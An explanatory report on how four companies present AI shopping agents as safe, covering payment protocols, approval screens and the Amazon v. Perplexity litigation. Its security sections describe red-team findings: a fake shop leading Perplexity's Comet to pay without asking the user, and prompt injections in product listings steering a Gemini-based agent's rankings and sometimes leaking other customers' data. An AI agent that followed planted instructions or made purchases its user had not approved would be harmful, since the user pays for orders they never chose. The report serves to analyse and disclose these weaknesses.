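# How OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Perplexity present agentic shopping as safe for consumers

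## What the four companies launched and what they promised

A shopping agent is an AI system that can carry out steps of a purchase for a user, up to placing the order and paying for it. With a search engine, the person still has to go to a shop, fill a cart and pay, and a saved card only speeds up the last step. Because a shopping agent can search, choose and pay without stopping, an early mistake, such as the wrong size or a dubious seller, can lead to a charge on someone's card before anyone has checked the order. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and the AI search company Perplexity have all released agents of this kind, mostly since the start of 2025, and each has told consumers why buying this way is safe.

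The products differ in how much they leave to the software. In the simplest, the AI finds a product and the user presses the button to buy it. The Stack, in *OpenAI launches shopping inside ChatGPT*, judged the word "agentic" premature for that reason. In the most automated, the user gives an instruction once and the software buys the product later, when the price drops. Both kinds require user confirmation, which means that the user approves either a particular order or, in advance, any order within set limits.

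### An $80 order through ChatGPT

OpenAI documented its launch in the most detail. Instant Checkout opened on September 29, 2025, and let people in the US buy single items from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. It ran on the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe. Under ACP, an agent sends the merchant an order and a payment token, which replaces the real card details. The token's issuer can restrict it to a given merchant and amount.

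Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for gifts for a ceramics lover and chooses a vase. When the user taps "Buy", ChatGPT sends the merchant's system a request to open a checkout session, with the item, quantity and delivery address. The merchant's system returns the cart: $67 for the vase, $8 for shipping and $5 in sales tax, or $80 in all. The merchant, not ChatGPT, calculates these figures. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, the technical rules for merchants, requires every later reply to include the full cart, so the user sees an updated total after changing the address or shipping option. This is useful because switching from standard to express shipping nearly doubles the bill in OpenAI's worked example.

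Payment begins only after the user has looked over the order, the address and the card, and accepted. OpenAI then asks the payment provider for a token and sets a maximum charge and an expiry time, according to *Agentic Commerce*, its documentation for merchants. The provider, in this case Stripe, ties the token to one merchant and one cart total, and ChatGPT passes it to the merchant. The merchant checks the order and the fraud signals on its own systems, then accepts or declines. If it accepts, it charges the $80 through its usual payment processor and ships the vase. The merchant's name appears on the card statement because the merchant, not OpenAI, is the merchant of record, the business that legally makes the sale, takes the payment and handles returns and disputes.

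*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists five restrictions on the token: amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry. Somebody who stole the token for the vase could not spend it at another shop or charge $800 with it. But all five restrictions concern the payment. If ChatGPT misread the request and put an $80 teapot from the same shop in the cart, the token for the teapot would be just as valid, and the user could catch the mistake before paying only at the confirmation screen.

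ACP also covers only merchants who have signed up to it. An agent can instead fill in the checkout form on a shop's ordinary website, as a person would. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Introduction* mentions this method as the alternative. It does not require the merchant's agreement, and any protection for the buyer comes from something other than ACP's restricted token. Amazon and Perplexity both have products that buy on other companies' sites this way.

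### OpenAI's promises, and the ranking of merchants

OpenAI's launch post, *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), contains three promises under the heading "Built for trust". Users stay in control because they explicitly confirm each step before ChatGPT acts. Payment is secure because the encrypted tokens work only for specific amounts and merchants, with the user's permission. The merchant receives only the information it needs to complete the order.

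The token promise matches the design of the protocol, but the confirmation and data promises are narrower than they may first appear. OpenAI introduced all three as suited to "this early stage" of AI commerce, which left it free to ask for less confirmation later. On launch day, Kahn (2025) wrote in *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT* that it was easy to imagine users one day authorising a purchase with a single prompt and no further check. The data promise is about what merchants receive. OpenAI made no matching commitment in the post about what it would itself keep from people's shopping conversations.

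OpenAI also addressed whether the agent is on the buyer's side, writing that product results are "organic and unsponsored, ranked purely on relevance to the user". It said that merchants paid it a small fee on each completed purchase, but that the fee did not influence the results and Instant Checkout items were "not preferred". In the next sentence, it said that when several merchants sell the same product, ChatGPT ranks them by availability, price, quality, whether the merchant is the primary seller, "and whether Instant Checkout is enabled".

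Read strictly, the two statements are compatible, since one is about which products ChatGPT shows and the other is about which seller of a product it lists first. Kahn's article needed an update the next day to make that distinction, but shoppers are unlikely to care much about it. Suppose two shops sell the same vase, one for $80 with Instant Checkout and one for $78 without. OpenAI had reserved the right to count Instant Checkout in the more expensive shop's favour, and it would earn a fee only on that shop's sale. The assurance that the fee is not a ranking input is therefore weaker than it sounds, because Instant Checkout, which comes with the fee, is one. OpenAI's innocent explanation was that buying in the chat saves the user some trouble, so Instant Checkout belongs in a ranking meant "to optimize the user experience". Without the weights, nobody outside the company could tell how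 often convenience outweighed price.

OpenAI still makes the general claim, but in softer words. *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, OpenAI's current help page, says "Product results are not ads", which is a smaller claim than "ranked purely on relevance", and notes that ChatGPT's ads are separate. When OpenAI introduced its shopping research feature, it also called the results organic and said it never shares users' chats with retailers. OpenAI no longer lists Instant Checkout among the factors for ranking merchants, but the feature is gone, so the change is no sign that OpenAI conceded the point. The order of merchants can still affect what buyers pay, because the price in ChatGPT's first answer is typically that of the first merchant listed, and OpenAI warns that this may not be the lowest available.

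### Google, Amazon and Perplexity

Google announced agentic checkout for Search in May 2025 and opened it to US shoppers that November. The user sets a target price, and when the price falls far enough, Google asks for confirmation and then pays on the merchant's site with Google Pay. In September 2025 Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that uses cryptographically signed records, called mandates, to show what purchases a user has authorised an agent to make. Google argued that these records would let merchants and banks establish whether the user had given permission and who was accountable if something went wrong. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol followed in January 2026 and covers more of the shopping process. According to the research firm Forrester, the protocol gained a shopping cart for agents, catalogue access and loyalty account linking on March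 19 of that year.

Amazon began testing Buy for Me in April 2025. It lets customers use the Amazon app to order items from a brand's own website when Amazon does not sell them. The customer confirms the address, taxes, shipping fees and payment method on an Amazon page, and Amazon then sends the encrypted details to the brand's checkout. Amazon's main claim was that the customer is "in control of the AI agent acting on their behalf". It also said that it cannot see a customer's other orders from the brand. The brand handles returns and customer service. Rufus, the chat assistant that Amazon renamed Alexa for Shopping on May 13, 2026, also offers Buy for Me. For Prime members, it can buy an item automatically when the price reaches a target they have set.

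Perplexity was the first of the four to launch, with Buy with Pro in November 2024. Forrester's *Zero-Click Search Comes For Checkout* likened Instant Checkout to this feature. Comet, the web browser that Perplexity released in July 2025, goes further, because its built-in assistant can click through a shop's site while logged in to the user's own account. PayPal joined as a payment partner in 2025, and Perplexity stressed that the retailer stays the merchant of record for purchases through PayPal. Perplexity defends Comet more broadly by saying that the assistant simply acts for the user, with the user's permission. Amazon has challenged this view in court.

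These claims mostly describe how the safeguards were designed, and a consumer in 2025 could not find out how well they worked. Neither OpenAI nor Amazon gave a figure in its launch post for how often the agent orders the wrong thing, although OpenAI has since acknowledged that its shopping research can get prices and availability wrong.

### The withdrawal of Instant Checkout

Instant Checkout lasted about five months. OpenAI quietly removed it on March 4, 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. On March 24, OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) explained that the first version "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide", so merchants would use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on helping people find products.

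Few merchants adopted the tools. OpenAI had said at launch that more than a million Shopify merchants were coming soon. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* reports that Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, told an investor conference on March 3, 2026 that only around a dozen of the platform's merchants were selling through AI tools, including Google's and Microsoft's chatbots as well as ChatGPT. Shopify had given a higher number, closer to 30 and rising, about a month before Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* appeared. The two counts are hard to reconcile because the larger one is older, but both are far below a million. According to The Keyword, Finkelstein said companies were waiting for the agents and integrations to mature.

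Larger retailers did take part, but their customers mostly did not buy. Search Engine Land's *Walmart* reports that Walmart offered about 200,000 products from November 2025, and that the share of shoppers who bought was three times lower inside ChatGPT than when people clicked through to its website. Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive in charge, blamed single-item checkout. He told Wired that customers feared getting five boxes when they wanted one, in remarks reprinted in Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026). Etsy told Modern Retail that it had not seen a large volume of sales either. A retail executive had said the feature would need live stock levels, coupons, loyalty schemes and store pick-up, among other things, and other merchants disliked handing their customers to someone else.

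OpenAI gave a commercial reason, and most of what retailers said fits it. Nobody quoted in these accounts blamed fraud or a run of mistaken orders, but trust did come up. Clayton Nelson of the travel company Expedia told Modern Retail that people prefer to book with a brand they trust and want to know they have support "if something goes wrong". In Forrester's March 2026 survey of people in the US, UK and Canada who regularly use AI answer engines, completing a purchase there was the least common use. This could reflect habit or caution, and the survey result alone doesn't show which.

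Either way, the service had too few merchants and sales to test its safeguards well, so its withdrawal is not evidence for or against them. The withdrawal did change which purchases the safeguards covered, because a purchase that began in ChatGPT could now end in Walmart's own payment system or on a Shopify merchant's website, under the merchant's rules and without OpenAI's confirmation screen.

On June 10, 2026, Visa said it had embedded its payment network in ChatGPT, so that the chatbot could complete purchases at potentially any merchant that takes Visa (Fortune, 2026). In November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which it says includes a security check for every purchase (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). OpenAI's promises matter more now that its agent can pay almost anywhere than they did when it was confined to Etsy.

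The companies promise users control, but a user could be approving either a specific purchase, such as this vase at $80, or whatever the agent finds within a budget. Merchants need agent identification, a way to tell that a visitor is an AI agent and which company runs it. The agent has to read the merchant's pages without falling for prompt injection, which is text planted in a page, listing or message that an AI agent mistakes for instructions. If the teapot arrives instead of the vase, the user can ask the merchant of record for a refund or open a card dispute (also called a chargeback), a request that the bank reverse the charge. But the merchant may have shipped exactly what the agent ordered, which leaves open who should bear the cost.

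## What the user approves, and what that approval proves

When a user approves a budget rather than a particular order, they have not seen the product or its price, so the shopping agent can get much more wrong.

### Approving a particular order

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13, 2026, requires the user to approve every order. It works with dots, OpenAI's personal AI agents, and for now only ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US can use it. The user adds a card once. When a dot is ready to buy, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. The payment network issues a token, with its own card number, security code and expiry date, only after the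 user approves. OpenAI says this is the first wallet that both requires a security check for every purchase and hides the card details from the agent.

Asking for approval before issuing the token probably protects users more than the fingerprint does. A dot that has misread a page or fallen for a scam can't pay until a person has had the chance to look at the order. The fingerprint adds evidence that the right person approved, which helps against a thief or a child with the phone. But it doesn't show that the person read the screen, and someone approving their tenth grocery order of the month may not. The token may also allow a charge above the approved total. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions an expiry date for the token but no cap at that total, which ACP's token did have.

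Amazon's Buy for Me and Google's agentic checkout also belong here, since both ask the customer to confirm the order before paying.

Perplexity's Comet did not always ask for the user's approval when the security company Guardio tested it. Guardio's August 2025 report, *Scamlexity*, describes how the company built a fake Walmart shop, opened it in Comet and typed "Buy me an Apple Watch." In some runs Comet refused or handed the checkout back to the user. In others it filled in the saved address and card details and placed the order without asking.

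Guardio sells security products to consumers, as iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* points out, so it has something to gain from alarm about AI browsers. It also did not say how many times it ran the test, so the results show that Comet could skip confirmation but not how often it did. In Guardio's scenario, the user had already reached the fake shop through a misleading advert or a spam email, so some people shopping by themselves would have paid too. Guardio's report contains no response from Perplexity. Perplexity generally defends Comet by saying that the assistant acts with the user's permission, but that covers this purchase only if a five-word instruction counts as approval of any seller at any price.

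The test came within weeks of Comet's release, and later versions may behave differently. Unlike Comet, a dot has no card details, so it cannot pay before the user approves. Comet could use card details saved in the browser's autofill, so whether it requested approval first depended on how the model assessed the page. The fake shop also received the real card number and could have tried to use it again.

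### Approving in advance

Amazon's shopping assistant accepts instructions such as "Purchase this t-shirt when it's $15 or less". Amazon says that the assistant checks prices regularly and, when the shirt reaches the target, either alerts the customer or buys it with the default payment method. This automatic purchase, called Auto Buy, needs no second approval. But the customer has already chosen the exact shirt and a maximum price, so only the timing and the final price are left open. The more likely problem is that the customer forgets the request, buys the shirt elsewhere, and then gets a second one.

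Amazon is more careful when the assistant chooses the product. Its Scheduled Actions can look for healthy children's snacks every month or restock pet food, but they only add items to the cart, and the customer has to check out. It seems sensible to let the software pay only for products a person picked.

OpenAI plans to let its agents do both. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the company expects users eventually to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" by setting spending limits, purchase categories or time periods. OpenAI says this will come with "enhanced safeguards", including biometric checks and clear records of authorisation, but gives no date beyond "over time". A $200 monthly allowance for household goods would be a far looser approval than the one for Amazon's T-shirt, because it would cover thousands of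 products from sellers the user has never heard of.

OpenAI had already moved in this direction in June, with its Visa partnership. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* gives the example of asking for wireless headphones under $150, with the user setting spending caps, approval thresholds and merchant restrictions. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that the two companies did not yet know what users would see. Wallet, which arrived five months later, was stricter than that plan because it required a check on every order. OpenAI deserves credit for starting with that requirement, but it has told users that it does not intend to keep it.

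Google's AP2 is the most detailed attempt to let other companies check approval that a user gave in advance. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added "Human Not Present" payments. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale, while the user is doing something else. In the same post, Google announced that it was handing AP2 to FIDO, an industry association that develops open standards.

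### How AP2 records an approval

The 2025 version of AP2 had three kinds of mandate. An Intent Mandate set the conditions under which an agent could buy while the user was away. A Cart Mandate recorded the user's approval of exact items at an exact price. A Payment Mandate showed the card network and card issuer that an AI agent was involved and whether the user was present.

Version 0.2 has only two kinds of mandate. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate covers what it may pay. Each has an open form, which contains limits, and a closed form, which refers to one finished order.

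Suppose a user at the screen wants a $90 pair of running shoes. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a statement of its contents and price. The agent then drafts both closed mandates and passes them to the "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code without a language model. The screen shows the user the order, asks for a fingerprint or something similar, and signs both mandates with the user's key.

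Each mandate contains a hash of the merchant's statement. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text, so the approval is tied to that cart only. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, the service that supplies the card. The provider checks the mandate and issues a token. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with its own cart and starts the payment, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that order.

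If the user is going away, the screen shows limits instead, such as running shoes for up to $100, and the user signs open mandates. These name the agent's key so that no other agent can use them. When the agent later finds a pair, it gets the merchant's signed statement and signs the closed mandates itself. It submits the open and closed mandates together so that the others can check the order against the limits.

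| Record | Signer if the user is present | Signer if the user is away | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of items and price | Merchant | Merchant | Merchant, against its own cart |
| Open mandates (the limits) | Not needed | User | Merchant for the items; credential provider for the payment |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | User | Agent | Merchant |
| Closed Payment Mandate | User | Agent | Credential provider, payment processor and, where involved, card network |

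AP2 has further protections for the absent user. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. To keep the agent from buying twice on one approval, it also forbids presenting another open mandate until the agent has received a rejection of the previous one. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, a merchant or credential provider can respond with an error that brings the user back to approve the final order.

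AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign with its own key instead of the user's. The signature then proves that the company vouches for the user's approval, and anyone relying on it has to trust that the company displayed the order properly and recorded the user's answer correctly.

### The safety argument and a bad pair of shoes

Google's overview of AP2 says these signatures provide "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent from the user" (proof the user cannot credibly deny later) and presents this as a direct answer to agent error and hallucination. The specification more modestly describes the mandates as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw", and leaves how the agent works out what the user wants outside its scope. That is a major omission, because an agent can show users an order that is not what they asked for.

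The argument that approval makes agentic shopping safe depends on three premises: the user sees the true terms, the approval binds the agent to those terms, and nobody can charge for anything else. If all three hold, no user pays for an order they did not approve. AP2's design supports all three reasonably well when the user is at the screen. When the user is away, the first premise has to change because there are no terms to see yet, so the user sees only the limits within which the agent will choose the terms.

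Suppose a user asks for a good pair of running shoes under $100 and goes to bed. A deceptive listing steers the agent to a poor pair at $98. The merchant signs an accurate statement that this pair costs $98, and the agent signs the closed mandates. The credential provider confirms that the price is under $100 and issues a token. The merchant checks that the item is a pair of running shoes, takes the payment and ships them. Every signature is valid and nobody has exceeded a limit, but the user has paid $98 for shoes they would not have chosen.

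Tighter limits would help somewhat. A list of approved sellers might have helped most here by keeping the agent away from an unfamiliar shop. But AP2 requires every kind of limit to have a defined method of evaluation that runs in ordinary code. Code can check a price, a brand or a seller's name much more easily than it can check "good", the part of the request that the agent got wrong. The user could name the exact model, but would then be doing the choosing, as with Amazon's T-shirt.

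AP2 also has the merchant check the limits on what the agent may buy. The credential provider independently checks the payment limits, so a dishonest merchant could not use this role to push the charge to $150. But the merchant checks whether its own shoes match the description.

Asking the user to approve the final order would give them a chance to refuse. But a screen like Wallet's shows the items, the total and the card, not the better pairs that the agent passed over. A keen runner might notice that the agent had chosen a bad pair, but someone who delegated the purchase because they know nothing about running shoes probably wouldn't. Their fingerprint would still prove that they approved the order.

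Google could fairly reply that deceptive listings fool people too, and that nobody expects a card payment to guarantee a good purchase. *AP2 Mandates*, in the documentation of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), says that the checkout mandate "protects business" and the payment mandate "protects funds", which is a reasonable job for a payment protocol. But "proof of intent" overstates what the signatures prove. In the shoe case, they prove only that the user set a $100 limit and the agent stayed under it.

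### Security studies of AP2

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) tested a situation close to the shoe case. They built a shopping system on the 2025 version of AP2, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and made-up data, and asked it for basketball shoes for outdoor use. In ten runs with honest listings, the system never put an irrelevant product first. When they put a prompt injection in one product's description, that product came first in ten out of ten runs, and in six of those the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. In another ten runs, they tried to get the system to reveal a different customer's data and succeeded twice.

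The samples are small, so two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. Ten out of ten is stronger evidence, but it comes from one request to one model, and newer models may be less vulnerable. The researchers also measured which product ranked first, not whether a person bought it. The system followed AP2's process for a user who is present, so a real shopper would still have had the chance to say no.

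Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined version 0.2 much more broadly. They catalogued 48 threats across five ways of building an AP2 system, covering transactions from key setup to record-keeping afterwards. They rated eight of these threats "high" risk in at least one of the five. No complete public deployment of AP2 existed to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight.

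Each of their scores is the average of a standard severity rating and a rating of how much the agent's autonomy worsens the attack, reduced slightly because the attacks are demonstrations. On this scale, manipulating what an agent reads before it signs scored 7.2 out of 10, where "high" begins at 7.0. Reusing a valid mandate scored 6.3 with one agent and 6.7 with several. The differences are small and the ratings involve judgement, so the exact order is unreliable. The scores are also for systems with no added defences. Still, Aviv and colleagues conclude about version 0.2, as Debi and colleagues did about its predecessor, that a valid signature does not ensure that the purchase reflects what the user wanted if someone has manipulated the agent beforehand.

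Jiang and colleagues tested the other two premises, that approval binds the agent and that nothing else can be charged. They modelled AP2, ACP and two other payment protocols in Tamarin, a program that searches for sequences of steps that break a stated rule. Tamarin's attacker can intercept and replay messages, and the researchers also treated the agent as untrusted. Among other things, they checked whether a single payment credential could take effect more than once. Of 86 cases, 46 reproduced known problems or served to calibrate the models, and 40 were new findings. The new findings are spread across all four protocols, not AP2 alone, and the researchers backed up ten representative ones with working demonstrations or similar checks. In general, each step could be valid by itself while the whole transaction no longer matched what the user had authorised.

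Better protocols can fix faults of that kind. For each violation, Jiang and colleagues identified the missing link between steps, added it to their model and showed that the rule then held. Version 0.2 of AP2 had already added defences against the reuse of mandates, after earlier research found that weakness in the 2025 version. But Jiang and colleagues did not analyse the general quality of the AI model, and a protocol with all their repairs could still approve the $98 shoes.

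Most of the proposed remedies for manipulation therefore don't involve the signatures. Debi and colleagues recommend filtering product descriptions and other outside text for planted instructions before the model reads them, and having separate software check any sensitive action the model attempts. Aviv and colleagues developed countermeasures for their eight high-risk threats, along with a scanner that developers can run on their own AP2 systems. A filter may well catch a listing with hidden instructions. It has much less to detect when the listing only contains false information about the shoes, such as invented reviews or a false claim about the cushioning, and the user then depends on the agent to be sceptical of it.

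## Whether merchants and shopping agents can trust each other

A merchant may want a say in whether shopping agents use its store, and may want to know when it is dealing with one. The shopper needs a seller who ships the right goods and doesn't misuse the card. Companies tend to call all of this trust, but a safeguard can provide one of these without the others.

Only merchants who had adopted ACP could sell through OpenAI's Instant Checkout, so they had consented to agent orders and knew which orders came from an agent. Google's AP2 also requires the merchant to take part, because the merchant signs the statement of items and price. Perplexity's Comet could shop without the merchant's cooperation, and Amazon says Comet hid that an agent was shopping.

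These safeguards do less to protect shoppers against dishonest sellers. At launch, OpenAI made promises about confirmation, payment and data, but not about how it vetted merchants. It ranked merchants partly by whether they were the primary seller, which may have helped against dubious resellers. AP2's signature shows which merchant offered the shoes, but a dishonest merchant can sign too. In some of Guardio's tests, Comet paid a fake Walmart shop, and no form of agent identification would have prevented that, because the shop was the impostor.

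### Amazon's complaints about Comet

Amazon v. Perplexity is the main legal test of whether an agent needs the merchant's consent. The dispute began before Comet. On October 31, 2025, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba wrote to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, that in November 2024 Perplexity's Buy with Pro was ordering from Amazon through a small number of accounts that Perplexity managed (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Customers could have trouble returning things because the orders were not in their own accounts. Amazon says Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies agreed on terms.

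Comet instead logged in to customers' own accounts. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives the chronology in Amazon's complaint. Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it. Amazon contacted Srinivas twice in September. The October letter gave Perplexity until November 3 to comply, and Amazon sued on November 4.

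Amazon's first objection was that Comet identified itself as Google Chrome. Browsers send each website a line of text, the User-Agent header, that names the browser. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that browsers have long used each other's names in this header, because some sites disable features for browsers they don't recognise. Chrome's header includes the names Mozilla and Safari, and the Vivaldi browser mostly uses Chrome's header. The blog's author used to work at Mozilla, which supported Perplexity in the appeal, but this history is still a good reason for a new browser to call itself Chrome. Amazon also says Perplexity changed Comet within a day of being blocked, and if that is right, the history is a much weaker excuse for the change.

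Amazon also argued that Comet put customers' data at risk. Kaba cited reports of prompt injection and phishing attacks on Comet, as well as the broad data-collection rights in Perplexity's terms. Perplexity replied that login details stay on the user's device, according to a news story on LexisNexis. That would reduce the risk of password theft from Perplexity's servers. But Comet sends screenshots to those servers to work, and a screenshot of an Amazon account could show an address or past orders. An attacker who takes control of the agent may not need the password either, since the user is already logged in.

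Agent identification could let Amazon watch an agent's orders more closely or ask for an extra check, but it would not make the agent better at spotting planted instructions. Some of those instructions could even be on Amazon's own pages, for example in a seller's product photos. Educated Guesswork doubts that the security risk alone explains the lawsuit, because fraudsters have easier ways to attack Amazon's customers, such as ordinary credit card fraud.

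The third objection was that Comet made shopping worse. Kaba wrote that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method and did not offer to add products to an existing delivery. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon was protecting its own AI tools and wanted to "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

Amazon has a point that a customer is worse off when an agent misses a cheaper delivery option. But an agent can also skip the sponsored products that sellers pay Amazon to place high in the results. Advertising brings Amazon $68.6 billion, nearly a tenth of its yearly revenue, according to *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026). People familiar with Amazon's later talks with Meta told Herrera that Amazon was worried about losing this revenue and about the quality of the search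 results an outside agent would show. Those talks concern a different agent, but they make it hard to believe that Amazon objected to Comet only for its customers' sake.

### Perplexity's argument from the user's rights

Perplexity's broader defence is that an agent has the same permissions as its user, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. On this view, a customer who may log in to Amazon and buy batteries may also have software do it. Perplexity compared Comet to the Safari browser filling in an address and card details at checkout. Amazon replied that Comet does far more than display pages, and that Perplexity had described the assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper.

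Educated Guesswork gives a fuller version of Perplexity's argument. Browser makers have traditionally seen the browser as the user's agent, which is why people can block ads, translate a page or have a screen reader read it aloud without the site's permission. If a site could dictate which software its customers use, it could also forbid ad blockers in its terms and sue the companies that make them.

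A user can only pass on the permissions they have, which is a difficulty for Perplexity. Amazon's customers agree to its Conditions of Use, which require agents to identify themselves. If Comet inherits the customer's right to shop, it is hard to see why it shouldn't inherit that condition too. Perplexity could say that the condition is unreasonable, or that it binds the customer and not the company that made the browser. Neither answer is absurd, but the second would leave only the customer answerable to Amazon for breaking the condition.

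### Who "accesses" Amazon's computers

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's protected systems and required the company to destroy the data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. Chesney paused the order for seven days. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals then extended the pause until it decided the appeal, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), so the ban never took effect.

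To win under the CFAA, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded its authorisation. It must also show that Perplexity thereby obtained information from a protected computer and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The deciding question in the appeal was whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all.

When a user tells Comet to find a 12-pack of batteries on Amazon, the browser on the user's computer requests the page from Amazon and displays it. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, where the AI model works out what to do next. The servers send back an instruction, such as to click a particular product, and the user's browser carries it out. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports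 that the court took much of this description from a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, together with Mozilla and others, and found that it fitted both parties' accounts.

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court read "access" as entering a computer system. The CFAA applies to "whoever" does this, which the judges took to mean a person or a company. The assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user accessed Amazon with the assistant's help. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's theory could have exposed ordinary users of agents to criminal liability. The California claim failed for the same reason.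 California's law also covers a person who causes unauthorised access, but the judges decided that Perplexity had not done that either.

Amazon had relied on Facebook v. Power Ventures, a 2016 case in which the same court held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook blocked it and told it to stop. Amazon had also blocked Perplexity and told it to stop. The judges distinguished the two cases because Comet's users reached Amazon through their own computers, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026).

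Amazon's best argument at the hearing was that if someone cut the connection to Perplexity, nothing more would go into the cart even with the user still at the computer, so the user could not be the only one accessing the store. Educated Guesswork answers that Perplexity could have put a less powerful model on the user's computer that needed no connection to Perplexity, and Amazon would presumably have liked that no better. But the blog also gives a reason to doubt the court's approach. Perplexity could send Comet instructions unrelated to the user's request, and the traffic would still come from the user's computer, so the browser's location isn't a very good guide to who is in control.

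Where an agent's browser runs matters legally, at least for now. This ruling rested mainly on the fact that the company's servers did not contact Amazon directly, but they do when the browser runs on them. Two agents that look identical to the shopper could therefore have different legal rights to access the same online store.

### What the ruling left open

The judges ruled only on "access" under the anti-hacking laws, based on the evidence at that stage of the case. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws for the assistant's actions. In a footnote, they added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

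This could hurt the people the ruling was meant to protect. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented alongside McCarthy, asked where the decision leaves Perplexity's users if Perplexity isn't liable. He suggested that Amazon might have claims against them under the anti-hacking laws or on other grounds. He also cited Ticketmaster's 2007 win against RMG, whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets, and asked whether Amazon might likewise win under a different legal theory. Amazon seems unlikely to sue many ordinary customers, because doing so would be expensive and unpopular. But it is strange for a company to tell consumers that its agent is safe to use and then argue in court that the user is responsible for what the agent did.

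Amazon asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" (quoted in MLex, 2026). The court refused on September 10. It had written in its August opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

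The case then went back to the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. No court has found this accusation to be true, but the August ruling depended heavily on how Comet communicates with Amazon, so different technical facts could lead to a different result.

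### Amazon blocks Muse

Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new personal AI agent, the evening before. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". The message cited the customer's agreement, not Meta's. Amazon was using the power that the Ninth Circuit's footnote had left it.

Amazon's reasons were much the same as with Comet. According to Constantin, Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself, appeared to capture and store customers' credentials, and bypassed the personalisation in Amazon's store. Meta had already said at launch that Muse "has no visibility into people’s passwords or payment methods", because it uses them from secure storage. The two statements can both be true, since Meta could store a password without exposing it to the AI model. That would protect the customer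 if someone manipulated the model, but not if someone broke into the storage.

Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said that apps that offer to shop at other businesses for their users should "operate openly" and accept a business's decision not to take part. She compared these apps to food delivery apps and online travel agencies.

### Buy for Me and the small retailers

Amazon's own Buy for Me also purchases from other businesses. In early 2026, small online retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without their consent, and some had found out only when orders arrived. Amazon replied that businesses gained new customers through the service and could opt out.

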